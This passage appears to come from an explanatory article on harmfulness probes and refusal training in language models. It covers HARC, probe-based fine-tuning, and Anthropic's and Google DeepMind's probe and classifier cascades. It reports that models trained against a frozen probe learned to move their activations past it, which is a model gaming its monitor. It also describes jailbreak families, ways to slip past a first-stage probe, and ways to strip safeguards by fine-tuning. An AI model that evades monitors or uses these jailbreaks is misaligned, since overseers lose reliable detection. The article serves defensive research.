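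No term in this loss directly compares the two signals, so a model could satisfy it by raising each one separately. Chua and colleagues describe the coupling as an indirect result of training. They recomputed the directions every 200 steps as the model changed. By the end, the harmfulness and refusal directions were much more closely aligned in the late layers, where they had been nearly perpendicular. In Llama-3.1-8B, the change was largest around layer 27, inside the trained range of layers 25 to 28, and earlier layers changed very little.

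Chua and colleagues tested the result with four attacks. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded. "Refusal training" is ordinary fine-tuning on the same data without the coupling loss or the penalty for changing harmless replies.

| Model | Rewriting | Persuasion | Nested fiction | Code obfuscation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 47.0 | 65.5 | 24.5 | 35.0 | 43.0 |
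| Llama, refusal training | 4.7 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 45.5 | 15.7 |
| Llama, HARC | 6.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 29.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 74.8 | 72.8 | 63.7 | 41.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen, refusal training | 15.7 | 27.5 | 9.0 | 50.5 | 25.7 |
| Qwen, HARC | 14.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 34.0 | 13.3 |

HARC reduced the average success rate by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen. Refusal training alone achieved a good part of this, reducing the rate by factors of 2.7 and 2.5. HARC's clearer advantage is that it did not make the models overcautious. On Llama, it lowered mistaken refusals of harmless XSTest requests from 10.9% to 3.5%, whereas refusal training raised them to 23.9%.

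HARC remained weakest against code-obfuscated prompts, which barely activate the harm or refusal direction and so leave it little signal to amplify. After training, persona and rewriting prompts had moved into the same region as plain harmful requests on the plane of these two directions, but code-obfuscated prompts still clustered with harmless ones.

HARC is also a limited safeguard for open models, because anyone with the weights can undo it by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed to defeat it.

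### Rebuilding refusal from a probe

A developer can also use the probe as a training signal. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a 2026 workshop paper, starts with models that have no working refusal mechanism, either because ablation removed it or because they never had one. The experimenters fine-tuned these models against a probe that detects harmful content in their replies, with a second loss term to limit drift from their original behaviour. They compared a frozen probe, one that continued training alongside the model, and one that was restarted from scratch at every step.

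With the frozen probe, the models kept producing mostly harmful replies. They learned to shift their activations across the probe's fixed boundary while still representing the harm in a way that another linear probe could detect. This is the shift by w·d described above, except that here training rewarded it. A low score from the original probe would then be evidence only that training had taught the models to evade that probe.

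The two updated probes followed the harm direction as it moved, so shifting the activations no longer evaded them. Harmful compliance fell substantially, and the models became modestly less useful. The models also gave less harmful output under adversarial suffixes. They interpreted the harmful request as a harmless one or changed the subject to something harmless, often in a flattering tone, and rarely refused outright.

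After the model was trained with an updated probe, a newly fitted linear probe could still separate harmful from harmless activations at every layer. This is reassuring for developers who want to monitor such a model with a newly fitted probe, but it does not establish that the new probe catches the jailbreaks that still succeed.

### Does coupling make the probe less independent?

Tying refusal to the harm signal could make a model refuse more reliably while reducing what a harm probe adds. This is an inference, since neither training study reports a probe's conditional miss rate before and after training.

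Consider again a test of 1,000 disguised harmful requests in which the model complies with 200, the probe misses 100, and 20 get past both. Suppose that training makes the model refuse every request whose harm signal is strong enough for the probe to flag. The outcome depends on whether the model also keeps its other reasons for refusing:

| Training | Model complies | Joint failures | Conditional miss rate |
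|---|---|---|---|
| No coupling | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Harm signal added to existing reasons for refusing | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Harm signal replaces existing reasons for refusing | 100 | 100 | 100% |

In both coupled cases, the model refuses everything the probe can flag, so the probe adds no protection. In the middle row, this does no damage because the same 20 requests still get past both. In the last row, the model looks twice as safe when tested alone, but five times as many requests get past the pair. This could happen if training weakened the model's refusals of requests that the probe misses, such as the rewritten prompts that had an active refusal signal but a negative harm signal in Llama-3.1-8B.

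HARC probably does better than either coupled case, because it strengthens the harm signal as well as its link to refusal. On the original Llama model, a harm probe on the prompt should miss rewriting and code obfuscation. After HARC, it should miss mainly code obfuscation. Suppose for simplicity that it misses all prompts of those types and catches all others, and that an attacker makes 100 attempts with each of the four attacks. The success rates above then imply:

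| Llama-3.1-8B | Successful attacks | Missed by the probe | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 172 | 82 | 48% |
| After HARC | 37 | 29 | 78% |

The conditional miss rate rises, but the number of joint failures falls by almost two-thirds. Refusal training without coupling would also produce a high conditional miss rate, because a safeguard that stops most of the easy attacks leaves mainly hard ones for the probe, whether or not the two share a signal. If that training left the harm signal unchanged, the probe would miss 50 of the 63 attacks that still succeed, or about 80%.

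The stronger concern is an attacker who adapts to the coupled model. If the harmfulness and refusal directions have cosine similarity c at some token, and a prompt moves the activation a distance δ against the refusal direction, the harm score at that token falls by cδ. When the directions are nearly perpendicular, an attack on refusal barely affects the harm score. As c grows, an attacker who searches only for prompts that stop the refusal will increasingly evade the probe too, even without knowing the probe exists. Zhao and colleagues read the two signals at different tokens, which may weaken this effect but need not remove it.

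A probe could stay partly independent of refusal by reading layers that the coupling has not changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were well separated from about layer 20, and HARC trained layers 25 to 28 with little effect on earlier ones. A probe at layers 20 to 24 might therefore read a harm signal that is still distinct from refusal. It would probably still miss code-obfuscated prompts, which clustered with harmless ones before and after training.

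## What do the probes in deployed systems show?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published tests of the probes they developed for their products. In Anthropic's main test, about 1.4% of recorded jailbreak attempts got a harmful reply past the probe. Google DeepMind's probe missed 2% of requests disguised with known jailbreaks, but 42% of requests that a language model had rewritten as stories. Neither company reports the conditional miss rate, which is the share of harmful requests answered by the model that the probe also missed. So the results give only indirect evidence of whether these probes fail together with the model's refusals.

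### How Anthropic's probe reads an exchange

Anthropic's probe looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most of the probes in earlier experiments scored a prompt once, but Cunningham and colleagues built theirs to keep scoring while the model writes its reply. At each token t, the score is

z_t = w·[x_t¹, x_t², …, x_tᴸ] + b

where the brackets join the activations from all L layers into one long vector. The service can stop the reply as soon as the score is too high. This gives the probe a second chance at requests whose harm signal is weak in the prompt but returns in the reply.

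A single odd token could trigger a false alarm, so Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on the average of its last 16 scores. Much shorter or longer averages worked less well. In use, they replaced the 16-score average with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number.

Each training exchange has one label for the whole conversation, although the harmful part may come late. If a harmful and a harmless exchange open with the same harmless text, ordinary training would push the probe to score that opening as 50% likely to be harmful. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues gave each token a weight proportional to e^z, where z is the averaged score. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange then has little influence on training, while a high-scoring false alarm in a harmless exchange has a lot.

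The labels were probabilities of harm ("soft" labels) from a text classifier that Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. Yes-or-no labels worked about as well.

Training on replies should also help the probe learn to detect harm instead of refusal, since plainly worded prompts rarely separate the two. If a reply contains harmful content, the model did not refuse, so a probe that tracked only refusal would do badly on such examples. Cunningham and colleagues did not test this directly.

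### The test on 7,000 red-team exchanges

Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers, who try to break a system's safeguards, sought information about these weapons. They excluded red-teamers whose exchanges had gone into the training data. Each classifier's threshold allowed a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public chatbot dataset. An attack counted as successful only if a language-model grader judged the reply harmful and the classifier never flagged the exchange.

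Attacks succeeded against the probe about 1.4% of the time, less often than against the smaller of two text classifiers and slightly more often than against the larger one, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. This fits the earlier evidence that jailbreaks suppress harm-related signals in some parts of a network and leave them active in others. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, a weakness that the WildChat threshold does not capture.

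Because success required both a harmful reply and a miss by the probe, 1.4% is a joint failure rate. It corresponds to about 98 of the 7,000 exchanges. The conditional miss rate depends on how many of the replies were harmful, which Cunningham and colleagues do not report. Three hypothetical totals show how much this matters:

| Exchanges with a harmful reply | Joint failures | Conditional miss rate |
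|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 98 | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 98 | 9.8% |
| 200 | 98 | 49% |

Comparing the classifiers with each other is more informative because it does not depend on that total. All the classifiers scored the same exchanges, and so the same harmful replies, so a classifier with twice the attack success rate also had twice the conditional miss rate. The probe's conditional miss rate must have been almost as low as that of the Haiku classifier, which is a separate network. If the probe had shared most of the model's blind spots, it should have done much worse than the Haiku classifier, as probes did against the best text classifiers in Karne's experiment on Gemma.

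Two features of the test may have made the probe look better than it is. First, the probe read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, but Cunningham and colleagues do not name the model that wrote the replies. Their earlier rounds of red-teaming targeted systems built around Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. If the exchanges came from those rounds, the jailbreaks had defeated the refusals of a different model from the one the probe read. Second, the attackers in those rounds faced only text classifiers, so they had adapted their prompts to evade those classifiers and not a probe.

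### Earlier figures from Anthropic

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, came closer to measuring the conditional miss rate. It tested probes on about 6,500 harmful prompts about biological weapons. About 2,500 of these had already drawn a harmful reply, so they suit a test of a second safeguard. But the replies came from Claude 3.5 models, while the probes used activations from a Claude 3 Sonnet model. The study also combined these prompts with the other 4,000 or so in its results, so it gives no separate miss rate for them.

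On the combined set, the best linear probes performed about as well as a text classifier 2% the size of the protected model. One of these probes kept a running average of its scores and took the highest value. A probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest text classifier tested. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues caution that probes might do relatively worse against attackers who target them directly, partly because a probe is built into the model under attack.

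Anthropic has published the kind of figure missing here for its first text classifiers. It reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a model without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. If every attack that succeeded with the classifiers would also have succeeded without them, the classifiers missed about 5% of the attacks that got past the model's own training (4.4 of every 86). The same two measurements for the probe would show how much it adds to the model's own refusals.

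### Independent of what?

Cunningham and colleagues measured whether their probe makes different errors from a text classifier. They used a rank correlation, which is high when two classifiers rank the same exchanges similarly from least to most harmful. The correlation between the probe and the Haiku classifier was lower than the correlation between the two text classifiers, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data.

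A weighted average of the probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores let through substantially fewer attacks than either classifier alone. Averaging the two text classifiers brought only a modest gain. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights using the test set, which favours the combination, but equal weights did almost as well.

This is good evidence that the probe adds something to a text classifier, but much weaker evidence that the probe fails independently of the model's refusals. Suppose a model complies with 100 of 1,000 attacks, and a probe and a text classifier each miss 100. In the worst case, the probe misses exactly the 100 attacks that the model complies with. If the text classifier misses 10 of those and 90 of the rest, it shares 10 misses with the probe, which is what independence predicts (10% of 10% of 1,000). A researcher who compared only the probe and the text classifier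 would conclude that their errors were unrelated, even though the probe missed every attack the model complied with.

Anthropic's results rule out this extreme case, but not a milder overlap. Only harmful replies counted as successful attacks, and adding the probe reduced the number of successes, so the probe must have helped catch some exchanges in which a model had complied.

Anthropic claims more broadly, in its summary of the research, that an attacker can trick a model's output but will find it much harder to manipulate its internal representations. The experiments on open models give reasons to doubt this. Code obfuscation suppressed the harm signal in Llama-3.1-8B's prompt activations, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's automated attack evaded a probe every time. Both experiments looked only at the prompt and used simpler measures than Anthropic's probe, so the weaknesses may not carry over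 to that probe. But Anthropic's summary does not report any measurement of how hard its own model's representations are to manipulate.

### When the probe decides what the text classifier sees

In the final system, which Cunningham and colleagues built around Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores every exchange. The text classifier reads only those that score above a first threshold. For these exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

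final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

This arrangement saves a lot of computation, but it makes shared failures of the probe and the refusal more harmful. In the worst case above, a text classifier that read every exchange would stop 90 of the 100 attacks that the model answered. If the probe comes first and scores all 100 below the first threshold, the text classifier never sees them, and all 100 get through. A jailbreak that suppressed both the refusal and the probe's score would therefore get past the text classifier as well. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned in 2025 that an attacker can avoid the stronger second stage by getting the lightweight first stage to rate a prompt as safe with high confidence.

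A low threshold at the first stage reduces the risk. During a month of live traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the text classifier, while the whole system flagged only 0.05%. An exchange can therefore reach the classifier even with a fairly low probe score. That score still makes a block less likely, because it counts toward the final score. For example, if the system blocked any exchange with a final score above zero, one with a probe score of −2 would be blocked only if its classifier score were above 2.4.

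Red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the complete system and made about 198,000 attempts. Anthropic offered them up to $35,000. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if a single method got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The red-teamers found one such vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no method got the system to answer all eight questions.

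| System | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for prompt and reply | 0.019 | 100% |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 0.009 | 150% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 0.009 | 28% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 0.005 | 3.5% |

The system clearly uses little compute, but its lower vulnerability rate is uncertain because it is based on a single discovered vulnerability. A second would have raised the rate to 0.010, slightly above the rates of the two systems in the middle of the table. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed some of the target questions between rounds.

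An attack succeeded in this test only if Claude answered and the probe and text classifier together let the answer through. The result therefore directly measures how often the safeguards fail as a whole. It does not measure how many attacks Claude refused by itself or how many of the rest the probe caught, so it cannot establish how much of the protection came from each part.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

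Kramár and colleagues developed probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from one middle layer, and only for the user's input, so they cannot detect harm that first appears in the reply. The research informed the probes that Google has since put into Gemini products, but its figures come from test sets, not live traffic.

The simplest probe scored every token and averaged the results. It missed 99% of attacks that the researchers had placed among large amounts of computer code, because the many code tokens outweighed the few harmful ones in the average. Suppose a harmful request takes up 50 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, each of its tokens scores +10, and every other token scores −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone.

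The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests avoids this by looking at ten tokens at a time. For each window, it computes

window score = Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j

where v_j is the score of token j and α_j is a weight that the probe has learned to give more relevant tokens. It then keeps the highest window score in the prompt. This probe missed only 3% of the long-context attacks, although its training data contained no long prompts. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

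In these misses, the harmful request was stated in plain words, but averaging diluted its signal. The cause was unrelated to a shared refusal signal, so a probe can miss a large share of attacks for reasons that do not affect the model's refusals.

The next table gives the miss rates on all five attack sets, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier for comparison. On ordinary short prompts, the false-alarm rates were about 1.1% for the averaging probe, 0.7% for the selected probe and 0.3% for Flash.

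| Attacks | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, plainly worded | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Long context | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Escalating over several turns | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Existing jailbreaks | 70% | 2% | 9% |
| Automated red teaming | 48% | 42% | 21% |

The 2% miss rate on existing jailbreaks is lower than the selected probe's miss rate on plainly worded attacks. Kramár and colleagues made the jailbreaks by applying known disguises, such as adversarial suffixes, to attacks from the plainly worded set. The disguises seem to have made those attacks easier to detect, perhaps because the probe responds to the disguise as well as to the request inside it. None of the harmless test sets contained harmless requests in the same disguises, so we can't tell from these tests whether the probe does this.

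The automated red-teaming attacks were much harder to detect. For each attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a story that made the request a natural part of the plot. The selected probe missed 42% of these, twice the rate for Flash. This may be because the stories weakened the harm signal in the activations but left the request recognisable to a model asked to look for it. But when Kramár and colleagues changed only how the same trained probe combined its token scores, its miss rate fell to 23%, so much of the information needed to detect the stories was still in the activations.

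### Did the model answer the requests that the Gemini probe missed?

Kramár and colleagues do not report miss rates for the requests that Gemini answered. For four of the five sets of attacks, they describe no check on the model's replies. For the fifth, the automated red teaming, they had a grader compare Gemini's reply with what a version without safety training wrote in response to the original request, because a rewritten request can turn out to be harmless. Their description does not make clear whether they kept only the stories that drew an equally harmful reply. If they did, then 42% is a miss rate for requests that Gemini answered, and a high one.

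Kramár and colleagues' success rates for the attacking model are easier to interpret because they are joint failure rates. An attempt counted as a success only if the prompt got past the monitor and Gemini's reply was harmful. After Google's automated search system AlphaEvolve had improved the attacker's instructions, single attempts succeeded 26% of the time. The monitor's conditional miss rate was therefore at least 26%. It would be 26% if Gemini gave harmful replies to all the prompts, and higher if it gave fewer. The paper does not say which monitor was used in this experiment, so the figure may not apply to the selected probe.

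They also told the attacking model, over up to ten turns, whether each attempt had got past the monitor and whether the reply was harmful. This worked no better than repeating the first attempt from scratch, but repetition is effective enough to be a concern. If every request had a 26% chance of success per attempt, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time. The true figure would be lower because requests vary in difficulty.

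Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the safeguards.

### Probes in the 2026 system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, a probe screens all traffic and escalates anything it flags as related to cybersecurity. A text classifier then runs, and its verdict and the probe's together determine whether the conversation is blocked. In June, SC Media described the same two stages in Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews its system card.

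The probe in Fable 5.1 only has to recognise the subject, which is easier than judging harm. Schwarz's experiments suggest that probes are well suited to this, and such a probe might also keep working against jailbreaks that leave the subject in the prompt. Anthropic reports no separate results for the probe that would test this.

Anthropic tests refusals and classifiers separately. It measures how the model handles harmful requests on Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but more permissive safeguards. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In a different test, Fable 5.1's classifiers got the maximum score for flagging harmful cyber exchanges. Neither result shows how often the model and the classifiers fail on the same request.

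In one evaluation of how its safeguards treat searches for software vulnerabilities, Anthropic had a language model grade samples of real traffic from its monitoring probes. If the probes selected that traffic, the samples would not include requests the probes missed.

Anthropic's automated attacker tests the safeguards together. It can call the protected model up to 400 times, detect when the safeguards block it, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Each task has a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files, and an automatic test checks whether the attacker achieved it. Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category, which covers methods that are easy to find, easy to use and effective across many tasks. It describes jailbreaking the safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

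An attack on this system can succeed even when the probe detects it. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 passes flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the system card, reports that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests occurred on this fallback model. If that is right, the classifiers detected those attacks, but the older model then complied with them.
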